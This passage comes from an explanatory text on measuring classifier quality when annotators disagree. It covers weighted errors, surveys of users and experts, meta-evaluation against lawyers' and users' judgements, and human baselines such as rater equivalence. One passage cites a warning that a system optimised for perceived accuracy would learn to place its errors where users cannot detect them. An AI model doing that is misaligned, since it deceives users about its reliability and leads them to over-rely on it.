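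The formula may also leave out something people care about, because it depends only on the number of labels. Lopes de Souza and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. One system answers with three vehicles, including the car, and another answers "car" and an animal. The formula gives the second system more credit, but a user may well prefer the first. In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), the researchers themselves compared answers that could include broader categories from a tree of labels with answers that could only list individual labels, using 500 inputs from each of two data sets. They preferred the first kind in 57% of cases on one data set and 71% on the other. This is weak evidence because the judges knew which method was their own, but it fits the car example.

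Users may also prefer some wrong answers to others, but the formula gives no credit to any set without the correct label. Someone who receives three wrong labels can at least tell that the system was unsure, unlike someone who receives a single wrong label.

### Asking what each confusion costs

A similarity matrix has a number for every pair of labels, so getting one from users takes more questions than getting a single weight. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, compared two ways to get the numbers from people, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck.

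Olmo and colleagues took weights from people in two ways. The first used labels for individual images. An earlier study had collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for 10,000 of the photographs, about 50 for each. Olmo and colleagues averaged these over all the images of a class to find how often people mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. For the second, they showed 50 people a grid of 36 photographs for each class and asked how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine, on a scale from 0 (highly unreasonable) to 4 (highly reasonable). The survey took about ten minutes and paid two dollars.

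The two methods measure different things. People rarely label a photograph of a truck as a car, so this mistake earns little credit under the image-by-image weights. It earns more under the class-by-class weights because people found it fairly reasonable when asked about it directly.

Olmo and colleagues trained one classifier with each set of numbers and one without any. They then asked other people to rate 60 errors on a harder set of photographs, using the same scale from 0 to 4. Errors from the ordinary classifier averaged .74, compared with 1.80 for the image-by-image version and 1.73 for the class-by-class version. The class-by-class numbers, which came from fifty people answering for ten minutes, therefore worked almost as well as the image-by-image numbers, which came from half a million labels. The class-by-class classifier was also nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on the standard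 test (91.2% against 91.9%), while the image-by-image one fell to 83.6%.

Each person would give only 12 ratings for the four emotions, one for each ordered pair. A hundred labels would have 9,900 ordered pairs, so an evaluator would have to split the ratings among many people.

The wording of the question matters as much as the number of ratings. Olmo and colleagues warn that a mistake can look strange and still do no harm. Taking a kangaroo for a boy seems odd, but a self-driving car would stop for either, whereas it might not stop for a bottle. If evaluators ask how reasonable each mistake is, the resulting matrix measures surprise. To measure harm, they have to ask about the consequences. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about donor hearts in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Instead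 of asking which of two patients should come first, as researchers usually do, they asked people to compare the overall results of two policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. They needed about 40 comparisons per person to fit a weight to each result. The delivery company could likewise ask its managers how many needless phone calls they would make to keep one customer, instead of asking whether anger resembles annoyance.

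Experts may be able to fill in a cost table directly. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists agreed on a reward or penalty for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis. A model trained with this table found 79.5% of melanomas, the most dangerous of the conditions, compared with 61.4% for the original model, and its average accuracy did not fall. In a further test, the researchers applied probability cut-offs from ten experts to the original model without retraining it. This found melanomas about as well as training on the dermatologists' rewards did, so the benefit came mostly from knowing how serious the experts considered each error.

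### Whose weights

Averaging hides how much people differ. Suppose that one cancer classifier finds two more cancers per 100 patients than another but raises eight more false alarms. The first is better for anyone who thinks that finding one more cancer is worth more than four false alarms. Eight of Ali and colleagues' ten participants think so, and the group's average weight also favors the first classifier, but the other two participants would choose the second. Instead of a single weight, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) keeps, for each of 80 evaluators, every weight that the person's choices between pairs of outputs do not rule out. An evaluator who does the same can check whether one system wins under every remaining weight before declaring it better.

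The same person may also need different weights in different settings. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents demanded significantly higher accuracy from AI tools at work than at home. The survey recorded stated preferences and did not observe what people did when a tool failed.

Differences between groups can be larger still. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and health professionals to choose between two versions of a scan for bowel cancer. The more sensitive version would find one more cancer among 5,000 people but send more healthy people for an unnecessary examination of the bowel. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 extra false alarms for that one cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the largest number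 on offer, so the survey may have understated what patients would tolerate. The median for both groups together was 2,250, and using it as the weight would represent neither group.

When participants accepted even the largest number of false alarms, the program showed them extra slides about the harms, and about a third of them then changed their minds. Boone and colleagues also repeated one question and included another in which one scan was better in every respect, to find people who had misunderstood the task. Any survey of this kind should have such checks.

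The people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who answer the survey. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that their table contains only doctors' preferences, and Boone's results for a different cancer suggest that patients might have set other penalties. Kay and colleagues asked potential householders about the alarm that calls the police, but the officers who would answer the false alarms had no say in α. The delivery company's managers likewise know what a needless phone call costs them, but only the customers know what it is like to be angry and get no call.

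## Testing a score against user judgements

Even when a score's weights come from a survey, its ratings of systems may differ from users' ratings. Meta-evaluation checks for this by comparing the score with human judgements of the same outputs. It works for any score, including accuracy.

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested whether equally accurate classifiers seem equally accurate to people. They used sentences from descriptions that people had written of a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy, and the task was to say which product a sentence was about. To find out how hard the sentences were, they had 54 crowd workers classify 129 of them, with at least ten workers per sentence. They then picked out three kinds:

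| Kind | Workers who chose the right product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | all | "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" (jacket) |
| Difficult | about 70–80% | "easy to care for, that is, to clean and to store" (jacket) |
| Impossible | about 40–60% | "I am going to buy a new cheap one" (laptop) |

The researchers wrote the outputs of five imaginary classifiers by hand, so that they could decide where the errors fell. Each of 225 participants saw one classifier's labels for 30 sentences and answered after each one whether the label was correct. The instructions did not mention whether a person or a program had chosen the labels. At the end, participants estimated how many of the 30 labels had been correct. That estimate, divided by 30, is the perceived accuracy:

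| Errors | Sentences | Accuracy | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, all on easy sentences | 10 of each kind | .73 | .66 |
| 8, all on difficult sentences | 10 of each kind | .73 | .73 |
| 8, all on impossible sentences | 10 of each kind | .73 | .78 |
| None | 10 of each kind | 1 | .82 |
| None | 30 easy | 1 | .95 |

The three classifiers with errors have the same accuracy and nearly the same F1 (.71, .71 and .73), but their perceived accuracies all differ significantly. People underrated the classifier with obvious errors and overrated the one whose errors were hardest to spot.

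Participants explained much of this themselves. When a sentence could have described either product, many accepted the label. One wrote, "I answered affirmatively unless it was obvious that the wording couldn't apply". When eight of the ten impossible sentences had the wrong label, participants accepted 67% of those ten labels, although someone who knew the right answers would have accepted only 20%. When the eight errors were on the easy sentences instead, participants accepted 21% of the labels on those sentences.

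Participants who saw the perfect classifier on the mixed sentences accepted 89% of its labels but estimated that only 82% were right, probably because they remembered labels they had accepted despite doubts. Ambiguous inputs therefore lead users to miss some of a classifier's errors and also to give it too little credit for correct answers.

### The price of an error

The perfect classifier had a perceived accuracy of .82 on the mixed sentences. Eight errors on easy sentences lowered this by .16, eight on difficult sentences by .09 and eight on impossible sentences by .04. If an error on an easy sentence has a weight of 1, an error has a weight of about .56 on a difficult sentence and .25 on an impossible one.

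Papenmeier and colleagues propose giving each input such a "perception weight". Kang and Mussmann's vote-based weights are similar. In the simplest version, an error's weight is the majority's share of the votes minus the minority's. If the votes are unanimous on easy sentences, 75–25 on difficult ones and 55–45 on impossible ones, the weights are 1, .5 and .1. The three classifiers then have weighted accuracies of .50, .75 and .95. Participants ranked them in the same order, but with much smaller gaps.

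The match is loose because the experiment was small. The estimated effect of each kind of error is a difference between two groups of 45 people and is uncertain by about .05 either way, so an error on an impossible sentence may have no effect. Kang and Mussmann have not tested their weights on users. In their experiments, the weighted error ranked classifiers almost exactly as the ordinary error rate did (rank correlation about .95 to .98). Such weights can change a ranking only if some systems make their errors on clear inputs and others on ambiguous ones, as Papenmeier's imaginary classifiers did.

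The experiment tested ambiguous inputs more than inputs with several right answers. Every sentence had a true label, because its writer had been describing one particular product, so the task resembles labelling the blurred photograph of a cat or a dog. If a system answers "barn" for a photograph of an ox in front of a barn, users can see that the answer fits and don't need to give it the benefit of the doubt. Some of Papenmeier's participants argued that both products were equally correct for certain sentences, but they were judging the text without its context. The experiment also used a single two-label task and made people judge every label, which users of a real product seldom do.

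### Lawyers choosing between distributions

Testing a score for predicted probabilities is harder, because few users have an opinion on whether .4 is the right probability. Kurniawan and colleagues solved this by showing practising lawyers two distributions and asking which was better. The inputs were real requests for legal help that could each belong to several areas of law.

The researchers trained two language models, RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA, with 13 methods each. For each of the 26 systems, they drew about 28 requests, and an average of 3.8 lawyers judged each request. Each lawyer first read the request and marked the relevant areas of law. The lawyer then saw two distributions in random order, one from the system and one from the votes of human annotators, and chose the more accurate one, "both" or "neither". The researchers hid any area of law with a share below .1. They then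 correlated how often the lawyers chose a system's distribution with the system's result on each score.

They later revised the analysis. In the revised version, one training method beats another if a lawyer selects its distribution but not the other's, and each language model has its own correlations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation:

| Score | First version, all systems | Revised, RoBERTa | Revised, LLaMA |
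|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | .69* | .67* | .54 |
| Soft micro F1 | .61* | .80* | .34 |
| Micro F1 | .44 | .79* | .00 |
| Macro F1 | .32 | .77* | .09 |
| Soft macro F1 | .29 | .75* | .21 |
| Entropy correlation | −.20 | .34 | .13 |

In the abstract of the first version, Kurniawan and colleagues wrote that their own soft score correlated best with human preference, although Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked first in their table. In the revised study, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, they call soft micro F1 one of the best scores, which is closer to the evidence. With RoBERTa, soft micro F1 came first, but ordinary micro F1 did almost as well, so the lawyers' choices give little reason to prefer the soft score to the hard one. With LLaMA, no score had a significant correlation, and Jensen–Shannon divergence came closest (p = .07). Jensen–Shannon divergence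 was also the only score with a correlation above .5 in all three analyses.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. With 13 training methods, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .80 runs from about .45 to .94, and the interval for .79 is nearly the same. The lawyers' ranking of the methods also changed with the analysis. Training LLaMA on vote shares ranked ninth of 13 in the original version and first in the revised one. Kurniawan and colleagues also advise caution because they tested only one collection of inputs. Other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same requests because the requests are confidential.

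The design also depends on the quality of the human votes, because all the soft scores measure how far a system is from them. If a handful of annotators produced an odd distribution for a request, a lawyer might rightly prefer the system's distribution, and no score would appear to match the lawyer's preference. An evaluator can find such cases by looking at requests where most judges rejected the human distribution.

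### What to ask, and in what order

Parts of both designs are worth copying. Suppose that the delivery company has several systems for labelling emotions and wants to know whether partial credit for near misses reflects what its managers think. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the score, including its weights and cut-offs, before collecting any judgements.
2. Choose a question that matches the purpose of the score.
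3. Have each manager label the comment before seeing any system's answer.
4. Show the systems' answers to the same comment together, in random order and without names, and allow "both" and "neither".
5. Add some answers of known quality, such as "joy" for an obvious complaint.
6. Compare the score with the judgements on comments, and preferably by managers, that played no part in setting the weights.

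The right question to ask users depends on the score being tested. "Would you accept this label?" tests a list of acceptable answers. "Which of these labels would you rather have?" tests partial credit by showing whether people prefer "anger" to "joy" when the best answer is "annoyance". "How many of these 30 labels were right?" tests whether an overall score matches users' overall impression. A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Papenmeier's participants accepted more labels one by one than they later believed to be correct.

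Asking for the manager's own label first limits the influence of a suggested answer, which was strong in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues on themes in health conversations. Showing two systems' labels together also helps. Managers in doubt tend to accept a single label, whichever system it came from, but doubt between two labels gives them no reason to favour either system. Without the "both" option, a manager who found both labels acceptable would have to choose one, and that choice would look like a preference.

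The planted errors show how far to trust the managers' judgements. If managers accept "joy" for an obvious complaint, they are not reading carefully. If they reject it there but accept most planted errors on ambiguous comments, their acceptance of a real system's labels on such comments is weak evidence that the labels are good.

Testing the score on separate data prevents circular results. If the weights came from the managers' preferences, the score will agree with those preferences whether or not it works on new comments. Kohli guarded against a similar problem by building training labels from the votes of 80 of the 100 annotators and testing against the other 20, and the conclusions held.

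### How many systems and how many inputs

A correlation across systems has one data point per system, however many inputs and judges there are. For an observed correlation of .70, the usual approximation gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Number of systems | Interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −.26 to .96 |
| 13 | .24 to .90 |
| 26 | .43 to .86 |
| 50 | .52 to .82 |

Six systems are too few to show even that the correlation between a score and user judgements is positive. Training many variants of one model, as Kurniawan and colleagues did, adds data points, but the variants may be so similar that people's rankings of them are due to chance.

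The number of inputs matters because each system's result with the judges is also an estimate. With 28 requests and about four lawyers each, the share of times lawyers choose a system has a standard error of between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on how often lawyers agree about the same request. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points across systems and the standard error is 7 points, even a perfect score would be expected to correlate with the observed shares at only about .10/√(.10² + .07²) = .82.

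Machine translation has a longer record of such tests than classification. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, examined six collections of human-rated translations, each with 11 to 17 translation systems and 25 to 35 automatic scores. The collection with the most systems had 595 pairs of scores to compare. Under the ordinary correlation across systems, 389 pairs differed significantly, and under a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, only 272 did, so at least a third of the comparisons were inconclusive even with 17 systems.

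Judging every system on the same inputs makes better use of the judges' time, because some inputs are hard for all systems and the comparison cancels that difficulty out. Gao and colleagues found that judging two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the estimated difference between them by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the collection. In the worst collection, the same precision would take almost three times as many judgements. The lawyers' first test drew a separate sample of requests for each system, which probably added to its noise.

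To compare two scores, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference between their correlations. One way to get it is to resample the inputs with replacement many times and recompute both correlations each time. This also shows how often one score has the higher correlation. Comparing separate intervals for the two scores would be too cautious, because both are tested on the same systems and judgements.

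### Agreement on single inputs

An evaluator with only two or three systems can test a score on individual inputs. For each comment, the evaluator checks whether the managers prefer the answer with the highest score, then counts how often they do.

Inputs on which two scores rank the same output higher cannot show which score is better, so it is efficient to collect judgements only where the scores disagree. *CREDENCE* (2026) did this for two scores of how well a system breaks a text down into separate claims. Five people compared pairs of outputs, and the majority agreed with one score on 45 pairs and with the other on 34, with three ties. The paper describes this as a consistent advantage in direction but says the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. If people had no preference between the scores, a split at least this uneven would occur 26% of the time, by a sign test. If the true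 split is 57 to 43, as the counts suggest, an evaluator would need about 400 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

A single figure for agreement can be misleading if people often disagree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, compared a language model's labels with those of five annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. They used Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance:

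| Sentence pairs | Among people | Model's majority label against people's majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All | .70 | .72 |
| All five annotators agreed (58%) | 1.00 | .83 |
| Less than 80% of annotators agreed (16%) | .04 | .37 |

Over all pairs, the model seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. But it makes plain errors on pairs that nobody disputes, which don't show in the overall figure because the disputed pairs lower the agreement among people. The 1.00 and .04 are partly a result of how the researchers sorted the pairs, so the informative figure is the model's .83 where it could have reached 1.00. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which two people label each input and a third labeller picks at random. When the two people disagree, the random labeller agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other, so random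 labels look better as the test includes more of these inputs.

An evaluator testing a score against user judgements should report how often the score's preference matches the judges', separately for inputs on which the judges agree and inputs on which they don't. A mismatch is a fault in the score when the judges agree, but when they disagree, no score could match every judge.

Correlation and agreement also don't show whether the size of the credit is right. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) reports this problem with an F1 score based on the words an answer shares with a reference answer. People rated almost all answers with a score above 0 as equivalent to the reference, so a score of .6 did not mean "twice as correct" as .3. To check partial credit, the delivery company could group the answers by credit and compute the share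 that managers accept in each group. If managers accept answers with a credit of .75 as often as answers with full credit, the score gives near misses too little credit.

### Using a score that is only partly right

A score that fails to replace human judges can still reduce the number of judgements an evaluator needs. Gao and colleagues combine a small set of inputs that people have rated with a large set that they have not. For two systems, let H be the average difference in human ratings on the rated inputs, s the average difference in the automatic score on those same inputs, and S the average difference in the automatic score on the unrated ones. The estimate of the true difference is

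λ × S + (H − λ × s)

where λ sets how much the automatic score counts. Suppose that the managers rate the answers of two systems for 200 comments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and favour the first system by .02. The automatic score favours it by .05 on those comments and by .06 on 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is .06 + (.02 − .05) = .03. The part in brackets corrects the score's tendency to favour the first system too much.

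For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the score is biased. With λ = 0, it uses only the human ratings. The best λ depends on how closely the differences in score follow the differences in ratings from input to input. If their correlation is r and the unrated set is much larger than the rated one, using the best λ cuts the number of ratings needed for the same precision by a fraction of about r². A correlation of .5 therefore saves about 25% of the ratings, and a correlation of .3 saves about 9%.

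Gao and colleagues propose ranking scores by their average r² over all pairs of systems. On all six collections, this measure distinguished more pairs of scores than the correlations across systems did. It measures something different, though, because squaring removes the sign. A score that consistently gives the worse answer a higher value would also rank high, and nobody should use such a score on its own.

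Gao and colleagues' test of GEMBA, a translation score that relies on a language model, shows the danger of using an automatic score alone. Confidence intervals computed only from GEMBA were narrow but contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of 95%. Combining GEMBA with human ratings kept that figure close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone. When few inputs have human ratings, the combined method's standard test can too often find differences that do not exist, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which compares the result with those produced by random changes of sign. They tested the method only on translations, so how many human ratings a classification score would save is still unknown.

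### Where users are poor judges

All of these tests treat the judges' opinion as the standard. That is reasonable if only informed opinion can settle the question, as with the tone of a comment whose writer nobody can reach. It is less reasonable if there is a true answer that the judges cannot see.

Papenmeier's experiment compared a classifier that made its errors on impossible sentences with one that made them on easy sentences, and users rated the first much higher. If a shop used them to send customers to the laptop or the jacket department, both would send the same number of people to the wrong place. A developer who optimised a system for perceived accuracy would learn to put its errors where people can't detect them. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that this could deceive users and lead them to rely on the system too much.

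Perceived accuracy still matters for some decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was better than human forecasters. A shop assistant who ignores a good classifier gets no benefit from it. An evaluator should ask people whether they would use a system, but should check its answers against the truth, if there is one, to find out whether it works.

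People may also prefer a wrong answer that comes with a good explanation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants estimated the probabilities of political and economic events and could explain their reasoning in writing. In the last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of these explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers had 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations and knew how each event had turned out.

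An explanation's average rating had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Its correlation with the explanation's length (the square root of the word count) was .62, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. The ratings did help identify some of the worst forecasts. In the lowest-rated third of explanations, accuracy improved as ratings rose, but in the other two thirds ratings had no significant relation to accuracy. A set of 60 reasoning patterns that a language model looked for in the same explanations had a correlation of .23 with accuracy.

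The raters had a harder task than most judges of a classifier. They did not see the forecast, and they rated how well the explanation followed a checklist of good practice, not how likely the forecast was to be right. In a second, independent study, people's ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the language model did. The first study's result is still a good reason to hide explanations when testing a score for labels. If system A wrote only "annoyance" and system B added three sentences about why the customer is angry, managers might reward B for the explanation rather than the label.

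### Waiting for the outcome

A score can also be tested against later events instead of user judgements. Chochlakis and colleagues did this on a small scale when they checked whether a higher semantic F1 went with more useful predictions of charity donations.

The accuracy of a single forecast is mostly noise. In the tournament, a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with their overall accuracy in the next, but at only .13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. An event with a probability of 20% sometimes happens, and a forecaster who gave it 5% then looks worse than one who gave it 50%. Averaging removes much of this noise. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over at least ten explanations per person, for 141 forecasters, the correlation between human ratings and accuracy rose from .07 to .40. The language model's patterns reached .50, which is not significantly better.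 An evaluator who tests a score on single outcomes should therefore expect a low correlation even for a good score, and should compare that correlation with a baseline's instead of with 1.

The easiest outcome for the delivery company to collect is the customer's own account. Papenmeier and colleagues had true labels for ambiguous sentences because the writers knew what they were describing, and the company could likewise ask some customers how they felt when they wrote. Customers who answer may differ from those who don't, and very angry customers may not reply.

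A business outcome, such as whether the customer orders again, is closer to what the company cares about but harder to interpret, because acting on the label can change the outcome. If a manager phones every customer labelled as angry and persuades them to stay, those customers will seem the most loyal. The company would then wrongly conclude that the label is useless.

Random assignment avoids this. Whenever two systems label a comment differently, the company chooses at random which label to act on, and later compares the share of customers in each group who order again. It can leave out comments that both systems label the same, since the customer gets the same treatment either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat orders from 70% to 73%, the company would need about 3,500 comments per group, counting only those the systems label differently.

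An outcome test of two systems can show which one is better, but it gives only one result to compare with a score. Most companies will never have enough systems in use to compute a correlation between a score and repeat orders. They can still check whether the winning system also had the better score, and whether the managers preferred it.

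## Reading and reporting a score when people disagree

Even a score that matches users' judgements is hard to interpret on its own. System B's vote share of .3 on the delivery comment is nearly as good as the annotators' own agreement, although it looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1. No answer could earn more than .5 here. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different annotators, 20 agree on annoyance, 6 on anger and 2 on disappointment, so two annotators drawn at random agree 31% of the time.

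A human yardstick is the score that a person would get on the same inputs under the same rules. It can change how readers interpret a result. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier of skin conditions on photographs from Stanford Health Care, some taken by clinic staff and some by patients. Its top-3 accuracy was similar on both kinds, between 71% and 74%, but dermatologists matched the reference diagnoses more often on the patients' photographs. The classifier trailed them by 17 points on those and by 5 points on the clinic's photographs.

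### Leaving one annotator out

The usual way to get a human yardstick is to treat each annotator in turn as if that person were a system:

1. Set aside one annotator's label for an input.
2. Build the reference from the other annotators' labels.
3. Score the label from step 1 against that reference.
4. Score the system against the same reference, allowing it as many answers as the annotator gave.
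5. Repeat for every annotator and every input, and average the results.

Step 1 matters because annotators always agree with their own votes. If each annotator's own vote stayed in the reference, the average vote share on the delivery comment would be .38 instead of .31.

The table applies the procedure to the delivery comment, using four scores and the distances between emotions from the running example.

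| Score against the other nine annotators | Random guess | Average annotator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | .25 | .5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-match, cut-off 20% | .7 | .8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vote share | .25 | .31 | .5 | .3 | 0 |
| Credit by distance | .55 | .74 | .83 | .78 | 0 |

B is far below the average annotator on accuracy, about level on vote share and slightly ahead when near misses earn credit. A is ahead on every measure, but this doesn't mean A understands customers better than people do. A system that predicts the majority's answer beats the average person on any contested input, because some people are in the minority.

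Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, used this procedure to compare dermatologists with three inexpensive general-purpose AI models. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses per case. Dolphin and Knowles held out one dermatologist at a time and used the other two as the reference. If the held-out dermatologist had named two conditions, each model could name only two. With the photographs alone, the results were:

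| Measure | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on a colleague's list | .744 | .684 | .568 | .551 |
| First diagnosis is on a colleague's list | .581 | .551 | .432 | .342 |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | .308 | .308 | .248 | .192 |
| First diagnosis is the colleagues' joint first choice | .286 | .291 | .218 | .171 |

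Whether Gemini matches a dermatologist depends on the measure. It is level with the dermatologist in the two lower rows and 3 to 6 points behind in the two upper ones. Its 29% in the last row would look like failure without the dermatologist's score in the first column.

The verdict is also uncertain. The comparison has 78 cases, and each figure has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, about the size of the gaps. The cases were harder than average because the public data did not show which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and Dolphin and Knowles could work this out mainly for cases with longer lists. They also counted near misses as errors. The list of conditions has four entries for the same type of fungal infection on different parts of the body, and a model that chose the wrong one got no credit. About a tenth of Claude's diagnoses used wording that the matching program could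 not map to the list, which Dolphin and Knowles estimate lowered its score on the last line by about five points.

A human yardstick has to be on the same scale as the system's score. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025), in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, describe a test in which the language model GPT-4 reached an F1 score of .55 at detecting moral values in online comments, while the annotators' agreement was .36 on Fleiss' kappa. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and F1 does not, so the two numbers cannot show who did better. Bulla and colleagues therefore computed an F1 score for each annotator against the others, did the same for GPT-4, and corrected both for chance:

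corrected F1 = (F1 − F1 expected by chance) / (1 − F1 expected by chance)

GPT-4 scored .48 and the annotators .43. For care, the easiest value, GPT-4 scored .61 and the annotators .58. For purity, one of the hardest, GPT-4 scored .31 and the annotators .16.

### How many people a system is worth

Being as good as one annotator is not enough if the company could pay three people to read each comment and take a vote. Resnick and colleagues propose a measure for this, called rater equivalence. It is the size of the smallest human panel that does at least as well as the system. An evaluator can estimate it from existing labels:

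1. For each input, set aside one annotator's label for scoring.
2. Draw one of the remaining labels at random and treat it as the answer of a one-person panel.
3. Score that answer against the label from step 1, and average over all inputs and many random draws.
4. Repeat with panels of two, three and more people, combining their labels into one answer each time.
5. Score the system against the same set-aside labels, and find the panel size at which people reach its score.

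In one of Resnick and colleagues' illustrations, the system has a rater equivalence of 1.96, just short of a panel of two. This corresponds to a panel with two people for 96% of the inputs and one person for the rest.

Step 1 sets aside one label rather than the majority vote of several, because a majority vote exaggerates agreement. Suppose that 60% of people would call each comment in a test set toxic, and a system always answers "toxic". The system agrees with 60% of people, but its expected accuracy against the majority vote is 65% with three annotators and 73% with nine, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. Resnick and colleagues prove that this distortion can reverse the ranking of two systems. When there is no true answer beyond people's opinions, they recommend scoring against each annotator separately and averaging the scores.

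A panel's score also depends on how it combines its labels. If it takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random, two people do no better than one, because every disagreement between them is settled at random. A system slightly better than one person would then seem to be worth more than two people. Under the log score, a panel that reports its raw vote shares gets an infinite penalty whenever the set-aside annotator chose a label that nobody on the panel did. Resnick and colleagues give a better rule, which uses the labels on the whole data set to estimate how likely the next annotator is to choose each label. They prove that this is the best possible rule for the log score.

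Ten labels per input allow panels of up to nine, since scoring needs one label. If the system beats the largest panel, the evaluator can only report "at least nine". The estimated rater equivalence also tends to be too high when there are few inputs. On the delivery comment alone, A's rater equivalence would be infinite, because no panel's vote can beat the most popular answer. The measure only makes sense as an average over many comments.

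### Setting aside people's slips

Some disagreement arises because people are inconsistent, and would choose another label if they saw the same input a week later. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate how often this happens and remove it before scoring. Their target is each person's primary label, the one that person would choose most often over many attempts. The method has four steps:

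1. Find inputs that the same annotator labelled twice, and compute r, the share of repeats on which the answer changed.
2. Convert r into p, the probability that a single label differs from the person's primary label. With two possible labels, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so r = 2p(1 − p) and p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
3. Correct each vote share s to (s − p/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kp/(K − 1)), where K is the number of labels. Replace negative results with 0 and rescale the shares to add up to 1.
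4. Draw at least ten labels per input from the corrected shares, and score the system against them.

Gordon and colleagues' main data set was 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. On comments where 55–60% agreed, people changed their answer 29.1% of the time, which gives p = .176. Correcting for this turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35. The paper's example gives 54% and 28%, which do not follow from its formula. If 15% of the votes on the delivery comment were slips, its 50–30–20 split would become about 53–29–18, so vote share would hardly change for A or B.

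In 2021, Gordon and colleagues found that the correction greatly lowered the scores of a popular toxicity classifier. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was .973 against majority labels but .726 against people's primary labels. Its recall fell from .827 to .499. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer had a ROC AUC of .734 against primary labels, so the real one was already close to that score.

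The .734 ceiling applies only to systems that answer yes or no. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher. For accuracy, though, no single-answer system can do better than always giving the majority's answer. Gordon and colleagues put this limit at 62.6% for judging whether articles are credible, 79.5% for rating adult content, 91.1% for naming the object in a small photograph, and 99.7% for choosing the sense of an ambiguous word. Majority labels therefore do little harm in the last two tasks.

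The correction is only partial. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, which showed that person's usual answer. The correction moved accuracy 27% closer to the value measured against those usual answers, and ROC AUC 36% closer. They also acknowledge that a system gets no credit for a label the person would accept but would not usually choose. If someone's primary label is annoyance but anger seems fair too, B still gets no credit from that person. Only a "select all that fit" question would show that the person also accepts anger.

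### Telling an expert from a guesser

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that uncertain reference labels can make a poor system look like an expert. Their model treats each judgement as a toss of a weighted coin. If 60% of experts choose the majority label on a yes/no question, another expert has a 60% chance of matching it, while someone guessing at random has a 50% chance. If 90% of experts choose it, the chances are 90% and 50%.

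"No difference" is too strong a claim. When experts disagree, detecting a labeller's skill takes more inputs, but it is impossible only when the experts are evenly split. For an 80% chance of a significant result, showing that a labeller with 60% accuracy is better than a coin flip takes about 190 inputs, compared with about 10 at 90% accuracy.

Elangovan and colleagues also tested the argument on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference labels for 500 images, and three others served as the human baseline. The table shows how far below those three the AI model Gemini 3 scored on F1, with images grouped by how the five voted. A negative number means the model scored higher.

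| Finding | Votes 3–2 | Votes 4–1 | Unanimous | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | −.03 | .07 | .22 | .15 |
| Lung opacity | .06 | .01 | .07 | .05 |
| Enlarged heart | −.03 | .02 | .35 | .02 |

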